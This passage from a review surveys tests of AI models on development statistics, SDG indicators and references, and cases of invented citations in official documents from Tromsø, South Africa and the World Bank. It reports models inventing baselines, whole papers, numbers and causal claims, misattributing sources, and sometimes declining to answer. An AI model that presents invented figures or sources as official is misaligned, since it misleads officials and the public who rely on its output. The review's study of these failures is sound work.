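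A drafter who used Perplexity's answer would record growth in every quarter, although the economy was shrinking by the summer of that year. Perplexity gave different figures each time the testers asked. Meta's Llama model, which they ran without web search, gave different figures in each of four runs. Google's search summary gave first-quarter growth as 9.6 per cent, nearly twice the official figure, although the correct page was the top search result.

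Refusals were also common. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures, DuckDuckGo's search assistant declined to answer, and ChatGPT refused on its second run. These responses would have left a blank in a table rather than a wrong number.

ChatGPT's first answer was correct for the last two quarters of 1973 and 0.1 points out for the first two. The ONS has at least two web pages with different figures for what seems to be the same measure, apparently because it revised the figures for the first two quarters at some point between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT may therefore have copied the figures from an older edition rather than invented them.

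The test used a single question, and answers changed from one day to the next, so it can't reliably show which product is best. The more useful finding is that the same tool could get the same question right on one try and wrong on another. One successful trial is therefore a poor reason to trust a tool with a whole table of baselines.

### Development indicators and smaller countries

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a far larger test on a subject closer to a development framework. According to 24matins' *Les statistiques de l’ONU se mettent à l’heure de l’IA* (2026), it collected more than 133,000 answers about global development indicators from six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. The average accuracy was 21.2 per cent. *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів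 ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same briefing, adds that about three in five answers contained no usable number, often because the models refrained from giving one.

The meaning of 21.2 per cent depends on how UNICEF counted the answers without a number. If it counted them as wrong, about 21 per cent of all answers had a correct figure and about 19 per cent had a wrong one, so the figures given were right slightly more often than not. If the average covers only answers with a number, almost four in five of the figures were wrong, and about 32 per cent of all answers contained a wrong figure. Either way, wrong figures were common, but the share of all answers containing one was well below the 79 per cent that the headline result seems to imply.

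About two days later, UNICEF repeated the questions with the same model versions. When a model gave a number both times, the two numbers were identical in only about half the cases. Official values rarely change in two days, so in most of the other pairs at least one number must have been wrong, unless the two differed only in rounding or referred to different years.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on questions about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 97.7 per cent of 642 questions on politics and 95.8 per cent of 689 on culture, but only 26.0 per cent of 5,358 on statistics. The statistical questions covered topics such as fertility, mortality and the economy, and their answers came from national statistical offices and the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys. Health plans in low-income countries often take their baselines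 from these surveys.

Overall accuracy ranged from 28.8 per cent for Chad to 58.4 per cent for Morocco. Statistics made up four-fifths of the questions. Assuming both countries had the average mix of questions and average results on politics and culture, the model answered about 12 per cent of the statistics questions correctly for Chad and 49 per cent for Morocco. This fits the prediction that baselines are least reliable for countries with few published statistics, but does not prove it. Accuracy does not distinguish wrong figures from refusals, so the model could have invented fewer figures for Chad if it declined to answer more often.

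*NaijaFacts* found that the gap between politics and statistics arose partly because numbers are harder to remember than names, but an effect of geography remained after allowing for this. The age of the statistics made little difference, as accuracy on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census was 9.2 per cent, no better than on questions about 2024. The paper attributes this to the form in which the statistics exist, rather than whether they exist. If so, publishing a figure early or keeping it online for years does little to help a model learn it. A census table in a PDF may count for much less in training than a sentence on a popular web page, which would make many baselines harder for a model to learn than a count of documents suggests.

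The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, also found problems with models' answers about American data. *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data* (Gutierrez, 2026) refers to a May 2026 evaluation in which models often gave low-quality answers to questions about education and workforce data. Giving Compass describes what appears to be the same evaluation, in which researchers put 100 questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote the questions from the viewpoint of people such as parents, data analysts and congressional staff, which makes them more realistic than a request for one cell of a table. But low-quality answers can be vague or incomplete without being fabricated, so the result is not a rate of fabrication.

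*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) has the most useful scoring scheme. The study tested four open models on 2,990 confirmed values for 18 indicators from a dataset called GAID, each for one country in one year between 2010 and 2023. It asked for each value in three ways: directly, in a comparison with the country's region, and as part of a narrative about governance. Each model answered all 8,970 prompts, producing 35,880 responses in total. An automatic procedure sorted each response as accurate, a confident fabrication, an honest refusal, a vague qualitative answer or a misattribution.

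These categories separate missing values from false ones, which a single accuracy score cannot do. The narrative prompts also resemble real drafting, where the request for a number is part of a paragraph about policy. A rule-based procedure will still struggle with some cases, because an outdated value and an invented one can differ from the current value by the same amount. Telling them apart requires checking old editions.

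The design also leaves out missing values, because the researchers started with confirmed values and wrote questions from them. The IMF's growth rates all existed too. This gap matters for frameworks because models are probably most prone to inventing values in a framework table where no official value exists, as with indicator 11.c.1 in October 2025. A test for that would have to include indicators without data and treat a blank as the right answer.

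### Recognising the SDGs and reproducing them

Results are much more favourable on tests of knowledge about the SDGs. In *ChatGPT*, Raman, Lathabai and colleagues (2024) gave the chatbot two sustainability assessments, the UN SDG Fitness Test and the Sustainability Literacy Test (SULITEST). They concluded that it showed "high SDG literacy". The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times.

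Raman and colleagues compared the tests' questions with the 17 goals and with eight general competencies, such as systems thinking and collaboration. The Fitness Test covered six of the competencies and SULITEST covered five. Most of the goals had too few questions in both tests, and some had none, so a test-taker could score highly while knowing very little about several goals.

Even a test with full coverage would not have measured fabrication if it used multiple-choice questions, because a model choosing from fixed options cannot add an invented indicator. The correct answer is already among the options, so the model only has to select it, and random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. A model asked to list the indicators of target 3.1 must produce each code and its wording, and must stop at 3.1.2 without inventing a 3.1.3.

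A list must also meet a much higher standard than a knowledge test, on which 98 per cent would be an excellent score. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of reproducing each of the 234 SDG indicators correctly, and its errors were independent, the chance of a list without any errors would be below 1 per cent. The list would contain four or five wrong indicators on average, which would make it unfit to publish as an official list.

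Models also judge documents better than they copy figures. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) tested GPT models on the IMF's Article IV staff reports, which are its regular reviews of member countries' economies. The models assessed how the reports covered links between the financial sector and the wider economy, and the paper compared their answers with those of human economists. On reports from 2024, the more advanced models agreed with the economists on 76 to 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions and 71 to 75 per cent of ratings.

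Those rates are far higher than the 14 per cent for growth figures with the publication loaded, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right if the answers are evenly split, and a slightly generous rating may still count as a match. Ganum and Atashbar also found an optimistic bias. An office that has seen a model assess a report competently might trust it to copy the report's statistics, but the IMF's own results suggest that this would be a mistake.

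### Policy briefs written from scientific papers

Besides filling in tables, drafting a framework involves explaining why a target matters and what evidence supports it, often from research papers. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of writing in *Sci2Pol*. They collected 85 scientific papers, each paired with a policy brief (a short version for policymakers) by the same authors. The pairs came from four Nature journals, on energy, climate change, cities and sustainability, and from the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*.

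Wu and colleagues built 18 tasks from these pairs and two existing datasets, and gave them to 13 models. Some tasks were multiple-choice, such as picking the next sentence of a brief. In others, the model received the full paper and had to write the whole brief or one section of it, such as the findings or policy implications. In three further tasks, models had to check claims, including 850 scientific claims and 700 policy implications that the researchers had prepared. The researchers concluded that even advanced models such as Grok and DeepSeek-R1 had substantial room for improvement.

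In the study, a review of examples with experts found four common failings. Models left out core findings, wrote in an unsuitable tone, made vague recommendations, and invented numbers and causal statements that were not in the source paper. The last failing is extrinsic hallucination, which occurred even though the models had been given the source. It is the study's closest match to fabricated policy content.

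A made-up example shows how both kinds of invention could enter a framework. Suppose a paper finds that districts with more midwives had fewer maternal deaths, and a brief reports that "hiring midwives cuts maternal deaths by 12 per cent". The paper found only a correlation and did not give that figure, so both the causal claim and the number are invented. If a ministry then sets its target at a 12 per cent reduction, it bases a real commitment on an invented figure. The citation would point to a real paper on the right subject, so a reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss both errors.

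The benchmark's writing scores do not measure how often models invent content. Wu and colleagues found that ROUGE and BERTScore, two common automatic measures that compare a text with a reference version, failed to capture the quality of a brief. They instead used a language model to grade each text, with a method they aligned with expert judgement. A grade for overall quality combines accuracy with other qualities such as style, so a fluent brief with one invented number might outscore a clumsy one with none.

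Some of the reference texts are also partly artificial. The published briefs for the 20 pairs from the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior* had no clear section on the policy problem or the study's methods, so the researchers had an OpenAI model write those sections from the paper and the rest of the brief. These sections made up almost a quarter of the reference texts used to judge the models on those two tasks.

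Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the models by training them further on good examples. They searched 5.6 million policy documents for ones that cited scientific papers and found 140,000 candidate pairs. They then used an OpenAI model to select the 639 pairs in which the document centred on the paper. The same model revised those documents to match the style of expert briefs. After training on them, Gemma-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, scored higher than the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

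This is encouraging for offices that want to run a small model on their own computers, but it does not show that the trained model invents less. Training on polished briefs could teach a model the form of a good brief without making it more faithful to the paper, and any detail the revising model added by mistake would have entered the training data. Counting unsupported numbers before and after training would test this more directly than a quality score.

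### Counting invented targets and indicators

None of these tests counted invented targets or indicators, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a count. The tests on figures gave models a real indicator and asked for its value, so their accuracy rates do not show how often a model invents an indicator such as 3.1.3. Raman and colleagues tested general knowledge of the goals, and Wu and colleagues tested writing from scientific papers. Models may well be more accurate on SDG codes than on figures, because the list of codes is so widely copied.

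Software that labels documents by SDG could be another source of evidence. If a language model assigns reports to goals and targets in its own words, researchers can count the labels that aren't on the official list, such as "Goal 18" or "target 3.10". They lose this information if they discard invalid labels before scoring or make the model choose from a fixed list.

A direct test would ask a model for the indicators under a target, or for a draft results table, and compare every entry with the official list. It would need two measures:

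invention rate = entries with no basis in any edition of the list ÷ all entries the model presented as official

completeness = official entries reproduced correctly ÷ all official entries requested

A model that lists 3.1.1, 3.1.2 and a made-up 3.1.3 has an invention rate of 33 per cent and a completeness of 100 per cent. If it lists only 3.1.1, its invention rate is zero but its completeness is 50 per cent. Without the completeness measure, a model could get a perfect score by writing almost nothing.

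The comparison has to include old editions so that superseded items do not count as inventions. Wrong numbers on real indicators need their own category. Reworded items are harder to classify, so at least two people should judge them independently. Entries that the model openly labels as proposals should not count.

The prompts should vary the factors that theory suggests matter. Researchers could compare a template that requires an entry in every cell with one that accepts "no official value", and questions about the SDGs with questions about a district plan that exists in a single PDF. They could supply the official list in half the trials. They could also ask what the nonexistent SDG indicator 3.1.3 measures, to see whether the model points out the error or answers the question.

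Such a test would have to be fairly large, because even a low rate of invention matters in a long document. Suppose a model reproduced all 234 SDG indicators and invented none. If the entries are independent trials, the true invention rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a plan with 40 indicators would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one invented indicator.

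## Tests of models on sources and references

Researchers have already run tests on this scale for references, which are easier to check than indicators in a district plan because library databases list most published papers and a program can search them. They counted invented references, errors in references to real works, and claims that the cited source did not support. They did not ask any model for goals, targets or indicators, so their results apply most directly to the "Source" column of a framework table and to the studies that a plan cites to support its targets.

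Tests can check three things about a reference: whether the work exists, whether details such as its authors and year are right, and whether it supports the claim. A model can do well on one and badly on another, and most early tests covered only the first two.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

Walters and Wilder (2023) checked references generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, they had the models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the unintended consequences of China's one-child policy. They then searched for all 636 references in library databases and on publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched those of an actual work, so a real article cited with the wrong journal name was an error but not a fabrication.

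By this standard, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Many of the real ones had substantive errors, mostly in dates and in volume or page numbers. About 26 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 62 per cent of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. The fabricated references looked credible because 98 per cent of those to articles named a real journal. One GPT-3.5 review contained a note that its entries were samples, not actual sources, but a user who copied only the list would have lost that warning.

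Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, found a much lower rate of invented references for GPT-3.5 a few months later. Of 102 references on ten topics in the natural sciences and humanities, 76 existed. The model gave the correct DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to one publication) for only 18 of 55 references in the natural sciences and 4 of 47 in the humanities. Versions of the same model produced 45 per cent real references in the earlier study and 75 per cent in this one, which shows how much these rates depend on the topics and the prompt.

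In an early trial closer to development work, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group asked ChatGPT and mAI, the bank's in-house version, for a short literature review on the advantages and challenges of the Doing Business indicators, the bank's former measures of business regulation. Staff compared the results with a structured review of the subject they had just finished. Both tools gave plausible answers that overlapped with the staff's findings, but many of the references ChatGPT listed were entirely made up. A plug-in for finding academic papers did not fix the problem. The group advised against using the tools for literature reviews but considered them acceptable, with caution, for background knowledge.

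In a related trial, the group asked ChatGPT to synthesise six of the group's own project evaluations. The broad messages were appropriate, but the model invented interventions that the projects had not included and text that was not in the reports. The group gave no counts for either trial, and both used models that are now several generations old.

### References about lower-income countries

References on poorer countries matter most for development frameworks. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025), a study from Keimyung University in South Korea, found that over 80 per cent of references were hallucinated when prompts concerned lower-income countries. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, wrongly credits this finding to Mugaanyi and colleagues, who tested no such prompts.

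That study asked four models, most of them small, for research on how people in ten countries seek, use and share information. Each prompt requested 20 real citations with valid DOIs, and a program looked up the DOIs in Crossref, a large registry. Among the 3,451 citations, generally more than 80 per cent of the DOIs for India, Kenya and Bangladesh failed this check, and close to 100 per cent failed for one model on Bangladesh. About half failed for the United Kingdom and South Korea.

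These rates measure how often DOIs failed, because the study did not check whether the cited works existed. Many real articles have no DOI, and the study mentions a Kenyan medical journal in which 45 per cent of references lacked one. A model that correctly named such an article would have had to invent a DOI or disobey the prompt. The rates may also miss some bad references, because the program accepted any DOI that worked, even if it belonged to a different paper. The sample included no countries in the World Bank's low-income group. It is still reasonable to expect worse references for countries with less indexed research, and Claude Opus 5's weaker results for Chad than for Morocco also suggest this. However, the rate of invented papers for Kenya or Bangladesh is unknown.

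### Ten models and 69,557 citations

Naser ran one of the largest tests of references, covering ten models from six developers and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. One topic was climate finance for developing countries. The models had no web search. In some prompts, they had to list at least eight papers from memory, either the most influential ones on the topic or the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025. In others, they picked five papers from a list that Naser supplied.

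A program compared each of the 69,557 citations with three databases, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave the closest match a score out of 100. The title was worth up to 60 points, and the authors and year up to 20 each. To compare two titles, the program divided the number of distinct words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. Naser called a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and a score of 65 to 79 a probable match. Only confirmed matches count as real in the headline rates.

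The made-up examples below show how the scoring works. They assume that the authors and year each earn full marks or none.

| Citation | Title | Authors | Year | Total | Headline verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Real |
| Right title and year, wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Real |
| Title of 14 different words cut to the first seven | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | Hallucinated |
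| Right title, wrong authors and year | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Hallucinated |
| Invented title, authors and year of a real paper | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Hallucinated |

A model could lose credit for a real paper if it left off the subtitle, but still get credit if it invented all the authors.

On this measure, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among fields, it was lowest in artificial intelligence, at 26.6 per cent, and highest in structural engineering, at 50.1 per cent. Naser suggests that models were trained on more of the literature in artificial intelligence because so much of it is free online. The rate was 74.1 per cent for requests for recent work and 55.0 per cent for requests for "seminal" work, and all ten models did worse on recent papers. This fits the theory that models err most on facts that seldom or never appear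 in their training text.

### Problems with the headline rates

Naser's rates are almost certainly too high as estimates of invented papers. Of the citations counted as hallucinated, 58 per cent were probable matches. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini check 75 of these using web search, and it identified 71 as real. It also identified 8 real papers among 75 citations that had scored below 65. Naser calls the headline rates conservative estimates, which would normally mean they were too low, but later calls them upper bounds. The later description is right, because counting real papers as fabrications raises the rates.

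If probable matches count as real, the ten models' fabrication rates fall to between 9.3 and 23.8 per cent. Applying the results of both checks to the whole set puts fabrication at about 17 per cent of all citations, compared with 42 per cent in the headline figures. This estimate is approximate because it relies on small samples and on a language model as the checker. Many of the probable matches were real papers with garbled details, which is a different fault from inventing a paper.

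The stricter threshold also exaggerates differences between models. The rate fell by 34 points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini in the headline figures, but by only 7 when probable matches counted as real. Claude Haiku 4.5 was worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 by 8 points in the headline figures and by under 4 with probable matches counted as real.

Gaps in the databases also push the rates up. Naboulsi, who checked citations in a similar way, points out that a missing record can make a real citation look fabricated, but not the reverse. Naboulsi therefore kept a separate category for citations that the databases could not settle, which made up 35 per cent of the 40,840 citations. Naser has no such category. Missing records would be a bigger problem in a test on development frameworks, which often cite reports by ministries and agencies that academic databases may not list.

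The two rates for recent and seminal work average about 65 per cent, which is higher than the overall rate of every model. This is probably because only the prompts for papers from memory specified recent or seminal work, while the overall rates also include papers that models picked from Naser's list. Naser does not say so, but the numbers roughly fit. Each model gave 1,515 answers, of which 303 belonged to a control without citations. Another 606 were answers from memory, covering 101 topics with two wordings and three repeats. The remaining 606 were probably selections from a list. With eight papers per answer from memory and five per selection, a model would produce 7,878 citations, and most of the models came fairly close to that. If 65 per cent of the citations from memory were hallucinated and none of the selected ones were, the overall rate would be 40 per cent, close to the actual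 rate of 42 per cent.

The reported significance test does not fit this explanation. If the two groups were of similar size, it implies that the comparison covered only about 23,000 citations, roughly half as many as expected. Naser may have used an even narrower subset. Both rates also rely on the strict threshold, so the gap between recent and seminal papers is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

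Naser's control instructions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, and none of the 3,030 control answers contained a formal citation. This result shows that the models followed the instructions, so Naser goes too far in taking it as evidence that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them. In Naboulsi's experiment, prompts that asked for long answers without mentioning sources led to at least one citation in 70 per cent of answers, so a drafter who never asks for references may well receive some anyway.

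### Larger and newer models without search

Naser left out the largest models and those that specialise in reasoning, so the results mostly describe small or older models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, covered a wider range, with release dates up to May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. Fifty of the removed references were themselves fabricated, so the models may have had no obvious real paper to name. The researchers searched four indexes for each title the models gave and reviewed close matches by hand.

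Across 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent named a paper that the search could not find. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, fabricated a paper in 98.4 per cent of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2 per cent, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1 per cent of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Only one other model declined more than 3 per cent of the time.

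Details were often wrong even when the paper was real. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77 per cent of responses, but Opus got every checked field right in 54.6 per cent of responses and Sonnet in only 19.9 per cent. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. In other cases they attached the wrong identifier, such as giving a heart study the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Someone who checks only the title and first author will miss such errors.

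Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete citation as part of *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, a study mainly of published conference papers. Every attempt failed, though the model's citations consistently had wrong authors, extra words or invalid DOIs. The researchers do not say how many attempts they made. Topaz and colleagues' larger test suggests that models without search may still invent whole papers.

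### Whether the source exists when models can search

Web search greatly reduces the number of invented papers. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, ran a trial similar to the World Bank's but reported counts. For eight research projects, experts searched the literature themselves while students gave the same task to three search-enabled tools from mid-2025. The tools produced 701 references. Of those the experts had not also found, 3 per cent were fabricated and 64 per cent were real papers with at least one wrong field, such as the year or link. When the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found no errors of either kind, which is promising but comes from a single project.

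The tools were weaker as substitutes for an expert's search. Under 6 per cent of the references appeared in both the experts' and the tools' selections, and the experts judged many of the tools' papers irrelevant. The overlap is low partly because the method counted the same paper as two references if the expert and the tool placed it in different categories.

Invented web addresses are more common than invented papers were in that trial. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, mostly released in 2025. It classed a link as hallucinated if the link did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 per cent for Google's deep research agent, a tool that carries out many searches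 and writes a long report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, so a tool that writes long reports does not necessarily invent a larger share of its links.

Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented once it went offline. This error could affect small ministries' websites more than those of large agencies. A link checker that the models could use while writing cut the share of broken links to under 1 per cent in three newer models. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent. The checker could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of links, usually because a website blocked it or required payment.

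Limiting a model to a fixed set of sources may work better still. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of 135 distinct citations when it could cite any literature it knew. In 27 of these, it attached invented authors or dates to a real paper's identifier. When the researchers restricted GPT-5.2 and a second model to the sources supplied, they found no fabrications among 168 distinct citations. With a sample of this size, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent. Ministries could similarly give a model only the surveys and reports their staff have already collected.

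### Whether the details are right

Search is less effective at correcting details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three search-enabled models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 real papers. Given each paper's title and first author or authors, the models had to produce a complete reference. They got 83.6 per cent of individual fields right but only 50.9 per cent of whole references.

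The errors were concentrated in some of the references. With about eight fields per reference, errors spread at random would have left only around a quarter of the references fully correct. Sometimes a model replaced the requested paper with a different one, so the author, title and journal were all wrong. In other cases, a single number was wrong.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers. Models with search should have been able to look up both kinds, so Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. The newest papers may also be harder to find because search engines have not indexed them yet. In development work, models may therefore be least accurate on the latest survey report, which should supply the baseline.

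When the models searched first and then revised their answers against a record copied from a library database, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 per cent. Giving the models the database during the original search helped less and introduced more new errors.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still accompany a false claim, and models with search do worst on this problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on researching questions on the web and writing reports with links. For the leading commercial models, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. The share of cases in which the page supported the claim was lower, ranging from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

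The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More searching made the claims less reliable, although at least 92 per cent of the links worked at every level of searching. Onweller and colleagues think that models confuse facts from different pages as they collect more. Reliability fell very steeply for GPT-5.4, but short searches tend to produce fewer citations, so the first row may reflect a small sample.

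The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that had no link, including sentences the link may not have been meant to support. A language model then judged each claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. When judging whether a page was relevant, this model saw only the page's first 5,000 characters. If the same limit applied when it checked facts, it would have missed any figure deep in a long statistical report.

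Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a different method and found a lower but still substantial failure rate. They put 11,200 questions from online expert forums to ten search-enabled models and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. In 30.6 per cent of cases, the answer distorted the source or made a claim that was not in it. In most of these failures, the claim was missing from the page altogether. The judge was again a language model, GPT-4o-mini, but it agreed well with human reviewers on samples of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58 per cent of the cited pages, so the failure rate for the rest is unknown.

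The study also rated whether each type of source suited the subject, for example whether a medical answer cited a health agency or a personal blog. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3 per cent of cases, and 30.1 per cent of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3 and 8.0 per cent. Misrepresenting suitable sources is more dangerous in a results table, because a reviewer who sees a link to the WHO or a national statistics office beside a baseline is likely to trust the number, even if it appears nowhere on the linked page.

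## Fabricated material found in published government and development documents

Since early 2025, a Norwegian municipality, the World Bank, the South African government and the US health department have all published documents that cited studies that do not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered two more such documents to governments in Australia and Canada. The false material found in these documents was all references, except for one invented quotation from a judge, and included no invented goals, targets, indicators or baselines. The cases matter for development frameworks because they show what official checks can miss. They have also started a dispute about whether invented evidence does harm when the decision would have been the same without it.

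### School closures in Tromsø

On 18 February 2025 the administration of Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, published a proposal for reorganising its kindergartens and schools and asked the public for comments. The evidence document published with the proposal cited seven works that did not exist. The municipal council had decided in October 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools, with a guideline maximum of 600 pupils in primary schools and 900 in lower secondary schools.

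The fullest account of what went wrong is PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned. It relies on interviews and internal documents that PwC did not independently verify. A three-person working group did most of the writing. The project encouraged its members to use AI to lighten this work, and they mainly used ChatGPT through private accounts. Someone gave ChatGPT a finished passage on school size to summarise and then asked it for sources. It added references, including some to research that nobody had done. In Naboulsi's experiments, too, models fabricated more citations when the prompt asked for them.

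The references looked ordinary and included a 2018 book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor, and a 2019 report attributed to NOVA, a real research institute. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009*, Nordahl told a local newspaper that misinterpretation was not new, but that citing a work that had never been written was new.

Staff at the University of Tromsø found the errors when they checked the references while preparing the teacher training programme's response to the consultation. The AI Incident Database credits residents with the discovery, but PwC's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. The municipality learned of the problem on 27 March. By then the evidence document had been public for more than five weeks, and the municipality had held a series of public meetings about the proposal.

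People inside the project had nearly caught the problem earlier. Someone left a comment in the working draft asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody was responsible for following it up. The working group started checking the reference list but did not finish. Its members had too many tasks, and management had brought the deadline forward by two days. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the project presented them to the heads of the municipality's units the following Monday. The project's risk assessment listed 21 risks, such as local opposition and unsafe routes to school. AI was not among them, although the notes of one meeting included a warning to be careful with it.

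The municipality's AI policy of September 2024 required staff to label unreviewed AI text and never to assume it was correct. But staff received no training in the policy, and PwC could not establish whether it was already in force when the group used ChatGPT. Some members of the working group had never heard of the education department's procedure for political cases, which included a review by a manager. Each writer checked their own text, and nobody had final responsibility for the whole document.

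The municipality admitted that some of the sources did not exist and that the project had used AI. It stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. PwC confirmed in June 2025 that AI had invented the sources. PwC blamed weak project management and the municipality's decision to start using AI before it was ready.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

In March 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy that contained false references for public comment. The draft proposed several new institutions, including a national AI commission, an ethics board and an AI ombudsperson. The government published it on 10 April, and two weeks later News24 reported that some of the articles in its reference list did not exist. At least six of the 67 academic references were false, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The journals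 were real, but editors at three of them confirmed to News24 that their journals had never published the articles.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said that the department had confirmed that the draft contained fictitious sources and that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control.

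Malatsi thought it most plausible that the drafters had used an AI tool and had not checked the references it produced. This is the minister's inference, not an admission by the drafters, and the false references do not show who or what wrote the rest of the text. The Next Web's headline, that South Africa used AI to write the policy, therefore goes further than the evidence. The number of false references is a minimum, because nobody had publicly confirmed at that point that the other 61 were genuine.

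Replacing the draft has taken much longer than withdrawing it. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported that Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June. The title of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from Malatsi's explanation of the failure. As of late October, the new draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and the public could comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. If the department keeps to this timetable, the public will see a replacement about a year after the first draft appeared.

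Parliament has had difficulty following the policy's revision. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief members on it. By then, members were considering a separate AI law.

### A World Bank report on obesity

The World Bank case is the closest to ordinary development work. In March 2025 the bank published *Nourishing Tomorrow*, a report on how food systems contribute to rising obesity in South Asia. Three of its four authors worked for the bank. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore who has studied predatory journals (journals that charge authors a fee and do little or no real review), came across the report in a WhatsApp group for sports scientists, where a member had pointed out that it cited some suspect publications.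 Azam looked more closely and found several references that seemed wrong.

Retraction Watch, which reports on flawed and withdrawn research, did a fuller check of the World Bank report's references in *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references*. It reviewed 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. It also looked for 32 of the 218 reports, policy documents and news articles cited, and could not find or verify at least 14 of those 32.

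The failure rate was therefore 9 per cent for academic articles and at least 44 per cent for the other sources. The two rates are not directly comparable, because an article missing from its own journal is almost certainly invented or badly garbled, whereas a ministry's report may have gone offline. Retraction Watch does not explain how it chose the 32, so the higher rate may not hold for the remaining 186. However, most baselines come from reports and policy documents, so failing to trace almost half of a sample is a serious problem even if all the missing documents once existed.

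The bank took the report down for review after an inquiry from Retraction Watch and said it would republish it with a note describing any corrections. Users had downloaded the report 133 times. The bank did not answer a question about how it reviews reports, and the authors did not respond when asked how the references got there. It is therefore unclear what checks the report had passed or whether AI was involved. People can also cite nonexistent papers without using AI, for example by copying a garbled reference from another publication.

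### Deloitte's reports for Australia and for Newfoundland and Labrador

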